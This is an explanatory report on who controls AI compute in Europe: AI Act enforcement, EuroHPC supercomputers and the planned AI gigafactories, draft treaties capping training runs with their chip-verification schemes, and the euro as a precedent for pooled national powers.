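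### What a member state can do about a training run on its soil

If a developer plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP in Spain, the Spanish government cannot enforce the AI Act's model rules against the developer. Once the rules apply to the model, national authorities can request its technical documentation, but only the European Commission can evaluate the model or fine the provider for breaking these rules. If the developer does not plan to offer the model on the European market, it is doubtful that national authorities have a right even to the documentation.

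Spain keeps the usual powers of a host state, which are most useful before construction. The 3,200 chips in the example would draw about four megawatts before cooling, so they could fit in an existing data centre without a new grid connection. A frontier training run needs far more power and usually new buildings, so the developer has to apply for permits, which the authorities can delay or refuse. Governments can also influence training through what they buy or fund, including public supercomputers.

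A national cap on training would be legally risky. The Act's first recital says that it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act allows this. A government could reply that the recital refers to systems, not models, and that the Act does not cover unreleased models. But a developer could challenge the cap under the EU's rules on the free movement of services. An intervention on grounds of national security would have a firmer legal basis, provided the government could show a real threat.

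A member state can challenge a Commission decision about a model before the Court of Justice, but the decision normally stays in force during the case. A state can also sue the Commission for failing to act when the law requires it to, but this will rarely help because the AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to investigate.

### The arguments over central enforcement

The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the Act was partly meant to keep member states from adopting diverging AI rules. Avoiding divergence is also a good reason to have one supervisor for general-purpose models. The same model is on sale in all 27 countries, so 27 evaluations would mostly repeat each other, and few countries could carry one out well. Virkkunen says that the models are becoming harder to assess and that assessing them takes expertise and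 time, and even the AI Office has only a few dozen people for it. A threat to withdraw a model from the whole EU also carries more weight than a ban in one country.

The argument is weaker for the AI systems that the Omnibus transferred, because their effects on people can depend on local institutions and language, which a national authority is likely to know better. However, Marcelin reports that researchers worry the Act is still mostly decentralised and could be enforced unevenly. The slow designations support that concern.

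Some member states opposed binding rules for large AI models from the start. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct. They worried that strict rules would hold back European companies. The final law kept binding duties, although providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

Industry has objected mainly to the burden and to legal uncertainty. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mistral later signed the code of practice, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the law and has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

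The American government treats EU digital fines as an attack on American companies. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Such a threat would be harder for a single member state to withstand than for the EU as a whole. But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it may be tempted to be lenient with an American AI company to avoid tariffs. If the Commission were lenient, no national authority could enforce the model rules in its place.

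The Commission has a similar conflict of interest over European developers. Virkkunen, who is responsible for enforcement, also says the most important task is to develop European models faster, so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Foreign companies may suspect that the Commission will treat European developers more leniently. Publishing the reasons for its decisions would help to reduce that suspicion, as would a scientific panel willing to send alerts about European models.

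## Supercomputers owned jointly by European states

The AI Act lets the Commission supervise models, but it doesn't supply chips. European governments use EU and national money to buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, all 27 member states, Iceland, Norway and, if they take part in the relevant EU programmes, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey. A government that helps pay for a machine receives computing time and votes in return.

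### Who pays, who owns and who votes

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU pays part of a supercomputer's cost and receives the same share of its computing time. The host country, or a group of countries hosting the machine together, usually pays the rest and gets the remaining time.

The Council of the European Union has since adapted these terms to AI. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) allows EuroHPC to set up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to training AI models with support for start-ups and researchers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added "AI gigafactories", which are much larger and mostly private. It also raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, which the member countries must at least match.

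| Machine | Owner | Most the EU can pay | EU's largest share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end or AI-optimised supercomputer | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and operation | 50% |
| Mid-range supercomputer | EuroHPC and the host countries | 35% of purchase and operation | 35% |
| Industrial supercomputer | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 35% of purchase | 35% |
| AI gigafactory | A consortium; EuroHPC can own the part the EU paid for | 17% of investment in computing equipment | 17% |

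The Commission casts the EU's vote on EuroHPC's governing board. It holds half of all votes and cannot split them, so no decision passes without it. The other half works differently for different decisions:

- On general administration, including who may use the EU's computing time, every country has an equal vote. Malta's counts as much as Germany's.
- On which machines to buy and where to put them, the Commission needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, with at least 65% of their population.
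- On the tenders for a particular supercomputer, and on its later sale or transfer, countries vote in proportion to what they paid for it. A decision needs 75% of all votes.

The Commission has 50% of the votes, so under the 75% rule the countries in favour must have paid at least half of the national contributions. A country that paid more than half therefore has a veto, and a country that hosts a machine alone always has one.

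### Who may use the machines

Researchers, companies and public bodies from any member state or associated country can apply for the EU's share of computing time, which EuroHPC normally allocates by peer review. Access is free for public users, EU-funded research and innovation by small companies. Most users must publish what they learn. Commercial users pay market prices and together can use no more than 20% of the EU's share. Only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI qualify for time on the AI machines.

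The EU can also demand direct access for emergencies or for its own security and defence. The 2021 regulation said that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, but the 2026 amendment removed those words.

### JUPITER

JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can perform 10^18 operations a second), is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. insideHPC's *EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Hosting Agreement for Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2022) puts its maximum budget at €500 million. EuroHPC provides €250 million, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provide €125 million each. According to EuroHPC JU (2023), buying, installing and maintaining the machine accounts for €273 million. Most of the rest is presumably for running it.

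EuroHPC is the sole owner of the machine, although Germany hosts it and pays for half of it. The two manage access in proportion to their investments, so each has half of the computing time. Each also has half of the votes on a sale or transfer, so neither can approve one without the other.

JUPITER's main section has around 24,000 chips, according to Kooperation International's *Launch of JUPITER*. They are Nvidia GH200s, which do 16-bit arithmetic about as fast as an H100. If they reach 40% of their peak speed, the time for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, is:

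- 24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^18 operations a second
- 10^25 ÷ (9.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.04 million seconds, or 12 days

(The exascale rating would give a misleading answer of 116 days, because it refers to the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulations.)

Training a model in the AI Act's strictest class would take 12 days on the whole of JUPITER, or 24 days if Germany used only its half of the machine's time. Commercial users can have at most 20% of the EU's half, or a tenth of the machine, so a company that obtained all of that time would need four months. These rules make JUPITER a poor place for a company to train such a model. The machine is also small by current standards. Its chips amount to about 0.5% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China can use.

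### The gigafactories

EuroHPC has a network of 19 AI factories, some of them still under construction. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) envisages gigafactories that would each cost €3–5 billion and hold more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory.

If the computing equipment cost €3 billion, the EU could contribute up to €510 million, and the participating states together would have to match it. The consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion and all the running costs. The EU would get 17% of the computing time, the states together would get another 17%, and the consortium would control the other 66%.

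The consortium would also manage the site. A body of representatives from the Commission and the contributing states would have to approve a few decisions in advance, including a change of ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU, and access for foreign customers who might pose a security risk. This would give the governments a veto over those decisions but little influence on daily use.

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the EU funding for each site, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required number of chips as multiples of the largest AI factory. With 25,000 chips as the base, the plan is roughly as follows:

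| | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Additional EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |
| Chips per site, phase one | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Chips per site, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |

The seven sites together would have 250,000 chips after phase one and 600,000 after phase two. The EU would pay €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only the first billion is available. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed on.

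#### Delays and doubts

The European Commission planned to open the bidding in the first quarter of 2026 but did not do so until July. It set a deadline of 12 November, then postponed it. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said that member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She also said that some national parliaments still had decisions to make, as Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports. Bids for the smaller sites are now due on 4 February 2027. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December 2026 as the new deadline for the larger ones. A site can take up to 18 months to start operating after the contract is signed, so one whose contract is signed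 in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028.

Some bidders doubt the business case. Fakti.bg, summarising another outlet's anonymous interviews, reports that few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The bidders also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them, because they estimate that only 30% of demand is for training. They would benefit from easier terms, but if they are right about demand, the consortia will have trouble paying for their two-thirds of the equipment.

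The choice of location also causes friction. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 locations, far more than seven sites can satisfy. During the negotiations on the 2026 regulation, the Council added the option of spreading one gigafactory over several countries, provided that at least one site is full-sized. This gives more governments a share, but a training run is easier to manage when all the chips are in one place. For ordinary supercomputers, EuroHPC simply requires a country that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine to wait five years before it can bid for the next generation.

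Eighteen member states have joined the scheme to buy computing time from the gigafactories. The other nine include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

### A joint model for mid-sized countries

The gigafactories would serve many separate customers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries go further and develop leading models together. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and their institutions include Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and Mila in Quebec.

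By their figures, the United States and China together have about 90% of compute and the EU has 5%. They argue that a country that cannot train its own leading models must either adopt foreign ones, whose suppliers could restrict service or withhold the best capabilities, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily. They think mid-sized countries can avoid this choice by combining their chips, researchers and specialised data. They also recommend concentrating on research that does not depend on matching American scale, and on reliable AI for industries that need to trust their tools.

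The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a summary of the same proposal, values the EU's AI factories and planned gigafactories at more than €20 billion. It says training a leading model is still affordable, "but the window is closing".

The seven gigafactories would together have 250,000 chips even without phase two, which is within the range of current frontier projects. But the EU and its member states would control only about a third of that capacity, equivalent to 85,000 chips spread over seven or more sites. They would have to buy the rest of the time from the consortia or persuade them to join the project. By the time the sites open, a leading model will probably need more compute than it does now, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves expect that keeping up will take significantly more investment. The whole gigafactory programme, including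 public and private money, is worth about €30 billion, roughly the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site alone. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with much less compute than American ones, but perhaps partly by distilling American models.

The figures on talent are less persuasive. The 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers said to have ties to countries outside the United States and China include people who come from those countries but now work elsewhere. A joint project would have to persuade them to return, probably in competition with American salaries.

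#### Governing a shared model

Abecassis and colleagues name CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The two are quite different models for governing a joint project. At CERN, member states contribute according to their national income and have one vote each. Airbus began as a partnership of national manufacturers that divided the work between their factories. A third option would be to allocate votes in proportion to financial contributions, as EuroHPC does for decisions on individual machines.

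None of these fully solves a problem specific to AI models. Governments can divide computing time but not a trained model, because anyone with a copy of its weights has the whole model. The partners would need to agree before training who may hold the weights, whether to publish them, and who can stop the model's use if it proves dangerous. They would also need a rule for departures, because a country that leaves EuroHPC loses its future access, while one that left a joint AI project with a copy of the weights would lose much less. Joint ownership of uranium enrichment raises a similar problem, since a partner can leave with the knowledge it has gained.

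### What a state gains and where it still depends on others

The main benefit of pooling for a host country is access to a larger machine. If Germany had spent its €250 million alone, it could have bought and run a machine with perhaps 12,000 chips. With JUPITER it has 24,000 chips for half the time. The total computation is the same, but Germany can finish a large training run in half as many days, and German researchers can also apply for the EU's half.

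Germany also has practical control over JUPITER, which it does not own, because the staff of a German research centre operate the machine and could stop a training run. If they did so in breach of the hosting agreement, the dispute would go to the EU's Court of Justice. A small country without a machine has neither this control nor guaranteed computing time. Its researchers can apply for some of the EU's share, which is still much more than most small countries could afford by themselves.

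A government that joins EuroHPC keeps most of its freedom. It can build its own supercomputers, refuse to contribute to a particular machine, or leave with six months' notice, although it must still meet its earlier commitments.

Countries that pool their resources still depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the hardware will remain American. The United States could require licences for these chips, as it does for Malaysia, and its limit on serving Chinese customers already applies to data centres in Europe. If it refused the licences, EuroHPC could keep running its existing machines but could not replace them with equally good ones.

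Buying together might give European governments some bargaining power. EuroHPC can negotiate framework contracts for AI processors on behalf of all the gigafactories. But even 600,000 chips would be only 3% of the roughly 20 million that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and Nvidia has many other customers.

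## Proposed treaties to cap training runs

Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. No state has adopted one, but the drafts are specific enough to show which powers a government would hand over, and to whom.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits on training. The four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which contains a full draft agreement. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

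| Draft | Training banned above | Approval or licence needed above | H100s that would reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no such level | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 320,000 |

(The last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.)

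The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would affect only the largest projects, while one at 10^24 FLOP would also stop many universities and small companies.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments accept only far lower risks from other technologies.

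They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore uses compute as a substitute, as the EU's AI Act does, with these rules:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance and takes place under monitoring.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
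- Further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might prevent major improvements to them.

These thresholds are low enough that a training run on all 24,000 chips of JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich, would pass 10^22 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^24 FLOP in 29 hours. For any run between those limits, the German government would have to send the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site in Jülich, would then each have to approve the run in writing, and Germany would have no vote on whether it went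 ahead. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could demand copies of the unfinished model or order a pause.

The technical body could grant exceptions, even above the ban, for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

#### Who decides

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which must agree on every decision and can each veto what the technical body does. They appoint the technical body's director-general, pay its regular budget and decide whether to admit other states to the council.

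The technical body can propose new training thresholds. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. Amending the agreement itself also requires only the council's consent. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them.

A country could therefore join the agreement and later be bound by rules it had no vote on. EU members can also be bound by laws they opposed, but they take part in the vote.

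An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is less lopsided. Published online to accompany a book by two MIRI researchers, it has a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by a conference in which every party has one vote. Most council decisions need a simple majority. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the later draft passes everything it learns to the United States and China.

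Scher and colleagues attribute the change to the balance of power. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that neither country will rely on anyone else's checks, and that a small council can react faster.

#### What a member would lose and keep

Within 120 days, each government would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and make sure it is in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined speed of roughly 253,000 TPP. The American rule on remote access applies at 12 million TPP, about 47 times this limit. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

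Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell finished AI chips to each other, but every sale of the machines that make them would need the council's consent. The Dutch government would lose the power over these sales that it is now defending against Congress. The United States and China could each veto ASML deliveries to the other.

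The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites. Each state would set up an agency to enforce these restrictions and choose the penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview a state's researchers, and that state's officials could attend.

Governments would keep control of smaller training runs, and they could let companies continue to sell existing models and develop AI for specific purposes such as diagnosing disease. They would choose their own methods for finding chips at home, under international observation. The draft encourages governments to help spy on countries outside the agreement but does not require it.

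#### Leaving or staying out

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition taken from arms control treaties. During those months it must disable all its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or send them to a place the council approves, so it would lose much of its AI industry by leaving. For the Netherlands, the equipment could include the machines in ASML's own plants.

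By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to states that never joined. Those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members decided to forbid that too.

Any member may take "protective actions" against a state, including one that has not joined, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. These start with sanctions where time allows, but can include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews whether each action was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so many governments would probably deny that it covers a training run.

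For outsiders, the agreement would work much like American export controls, with the added threat of force.

### How far verification reaches into a country

The least intrusive form of verification is a declaration, in which a government lists its data centres, chips and planned training runs. Other governments can compare the list with satellite images and sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could identify the owners of all but around a million chips.

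Tracking new chips requires access to factories in only a few places. Inspectors would follow each chip from production through packaging to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient today because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, thinks a chip registry needs engineering work but no new research.

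Inspections bring foreign officials into data centres. Ansari rates them as usable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. However, inspections require a lot of staff and can't continuously monitor what the chips are doing.

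The MIRI draft adds "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own territory, which no other country can do. Each of the two must therefore rely on its own intelligence services to find out what the other is hiding. The earlier draft required only a majority of its 15 council members to approve an inspection.

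*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of checks on how chips are used, for projects that run thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain unreliable until researchers solve a long list of problems.

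Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a group of chips even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The method gives inspectors raw evidence of how a known data centre used its chips, but they would still have to interpret it. It does not detect undeclared data centres.

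The deepest checks would be built into the chips, which could count their operations, produce proof of what they had computed or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor attached to existing chips, one version of which could be ready to install in less than two years. As a crude fallback in the meantime, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing.

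The surveys largely agree that governments could count and inspect known chips soon, while reliable automatic monitoring is years away. Finding unknown chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The MIRI draft's limit is only 16 H100s, so enforcement would depend mostly on tracing chips from the factory and on people reporting violations. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, but it would permit nearly all the training that Scher and colleagues want to stop.

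These judgements cover only the technology. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they say could limit verification before the technology does.

### Who holds the data and the key

The United States may soon introduce one of these checks without a treaty. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying the location of exported advanced AI chips. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland reported, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill alongside the MATCH Act.

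Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed method of verifying a chip's location. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

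The bill also allows simpler methods, such as inspections and sworn statements by companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). An industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

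On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which identifies and locates their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the Commerce Department will use the results in its audits. Location checks may therefore become a condition of sale for some host countries, whether or not Congress passes the law.

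The House version of the US *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require companies with an export licence to tell the head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learn that someone has moved, diverted or tampered with a chip. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), companies that need no licence would also have to give the department information on request. An American agency could therefore know that a chip had left a data centre in Johor before the Malaysian government did. Malaysia could reduce this imbalance by making operators send it the same location reports as a condition of their permits.

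Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Unlike a location check, this would let whoever held the key that signs the licences stop a data centre by not renewing them. If the United States controlled the licensing system, it would gain practical control over foreign data centres, which it now lacks, and host countries would lose one of the few advantages of having the machines on their own soil.

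Ansari considers remote disabling technically possible with more research, but politically speculative because many states would not accept such dependence on a foreign government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under the MIRI draft, remote disabling is one of the methods the treaty's council may adopt.

Who controls the chips under a shared key depends largely on what happens when the holders disagree. A single holder can protect a violator if stopping the chips requires every holder's agreement, or shut down a country's data centres if the chips need a licence that every holder must renew. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority between countries, and no prototype of a system in which several governments must approve a training run.

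### The lighter proposals of 2026

The proposals that American companies and governments discussed in 2026 would require much less:

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Developers of the most advanced models | Pass a law, organise testing and decide when to block training |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that agree to them | Nothing, unless it makes the limits law |
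| "Joint guardrails" | The United States and China | Nothing specific so far |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

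The plan would give a national government a power over training that the EU's AI Act does not give the Commission. It would not need foreign inspectors or a cap on compute. But if only American companies had to wait, each delay could shorten their lead over Chinese developers by two or three months. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

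OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

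A cap on perplexity would limit ability more directly than a cap on compute. Companies could not get around it with a more efficient training method, because the better model would also have a lower perplexity. However, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thinks a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour and can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. The proposal currently gives governments no role, and a company that refused to join would break no rule.

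The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced even fewer obligations. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

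Scher and colleagues expect governments to adopt their agreement gradually, and they sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders. Later the two countries would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. The incident channel resembles an early step on this path. The confidential reports and advance notice would require more of both governments, because each would have to collect information from its companies and give it to the other government.

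### Objections and replies

Many governments would refuse to let two countries decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China will dominate any agreement anyway, that others can join the council later, and that members would gain security and supervised access to chips. This is a good argument for giving the two powers a veto, but a much weaker one for denying the other members a vote, especially on amendments. The 15-member council in the earlier draft is one alternative. Another is a mixed system, which could require the consent of both powers and of a majority of the other members.

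The two council members would also learn a lot about their competitors. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body. The draft promises tight security and bars inspectors from taking data away, but it also bars the technical body from withholding information from the United States and China. Companies elsewhere would have good reason to prefer the earlier draft's confidentiality rule.

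Scher and colleagues accept that research and industry would lose a great deal. The world would forgo useful AI, investors would lose money and the United States would give up its technological lead. They argue that a research ban is necessary because better methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the same compute limit. They hope the ban will have little effect outside AI, but within AI it would be broad, since the leading companies mainly work on improving general-purpose models and chips. They estimate that those companies employ about 5,000 researchers. AI hardware firms employ around a million people, though only a small share of them do critical technical work.

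Tracking researchers and gathering chips in monitored buildings could also help an authoritarian government. The draft argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. Anyone else would have to accept certain surveillance in exchange for a speculative benefit.

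It is also doubtful that countries would comply. Both powers have strong military and economic reasons to cheat, and each could block inspections at home. Scher and colleagues rely on overlapping checks, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and the fear that other states would respond. They also expect that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat, because a superintelligence built in secret could kill them too. But a government might believe that it could control the technology, or that its rival was already cheating. The draft's own example is discouraging, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions to get its weapons.

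A cap on training compute may also miss part of the danger. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do much to advance AI research by themselves. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. The draft would let companies keep running such models, so inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and give it as a reason not to delay an agreement.

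The thresholds would go out of date because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. The draft would let the director-general lower the cap in a day, while under the AI Act the Commission can change the threshold only after a procedure lasting months. But the old cap would return after 30 days unless both council members had approved the new one, so either the United States or China could bring back an outdated cap by withholding approval. The earlier draft would have let a majority of the council make the lower cap permanent.

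## The euro: what member states gave up and what they kept

The treaties to cap AI training exist only as drafts, but European governments have shared control of their money since 1999. Twenty-one EU countries now use the euro. None of them can set interest rates, create money or change the exchange rate alone. They still decide their own taxes, spending and labour law, within limits that the EU has found hard to enforce. In 2015, when the Greek government was in dispute with its lenders and running out of euros, those remaining powers were of little use to it.

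### What passes to the central bank

Article 3 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) gives the EU exclusive power over monetary policy for euro countries. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro countries' national central banks carry out that policy. Siekmann points out that economic policy stayed in principle with the member states, although they must coordinate it.

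| Power | Who decides | What a national government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The ECB's Governing Council | Nothing directly; it may not instruct the central bankers |
| Banknotes | The ECB | Issue coins, in a volume the ECB approves |
| Exchange rate | Mostly the currency markets | Nothing alone, because all members share one rate |
| Taxes and spending | National parliaments | Decide freely within the deficit rules |
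| Labour law and pensions | National parliaments | Decide freely above EU minimum standards |

The ECB's Governing Council consists of six board members and the governors of the national central banks. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), the board members always vote, but the governors take turns using 15 votes. With 21 governors, those from the five largest economies and banking sectors share four votes, and the other 16 share 11. Germany's governor can therefore vote 80% of the time and Malta's about 69%. Decisions on interest rates need a simple majority. Votes count in proportion to each country's shareholding only on financial matters such as the ECB's capital.

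Governors do not represent their governments, which may not give them instructions and can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. A finance minister who thinks interest rates are too high can complain in public but has no formal way to change them.

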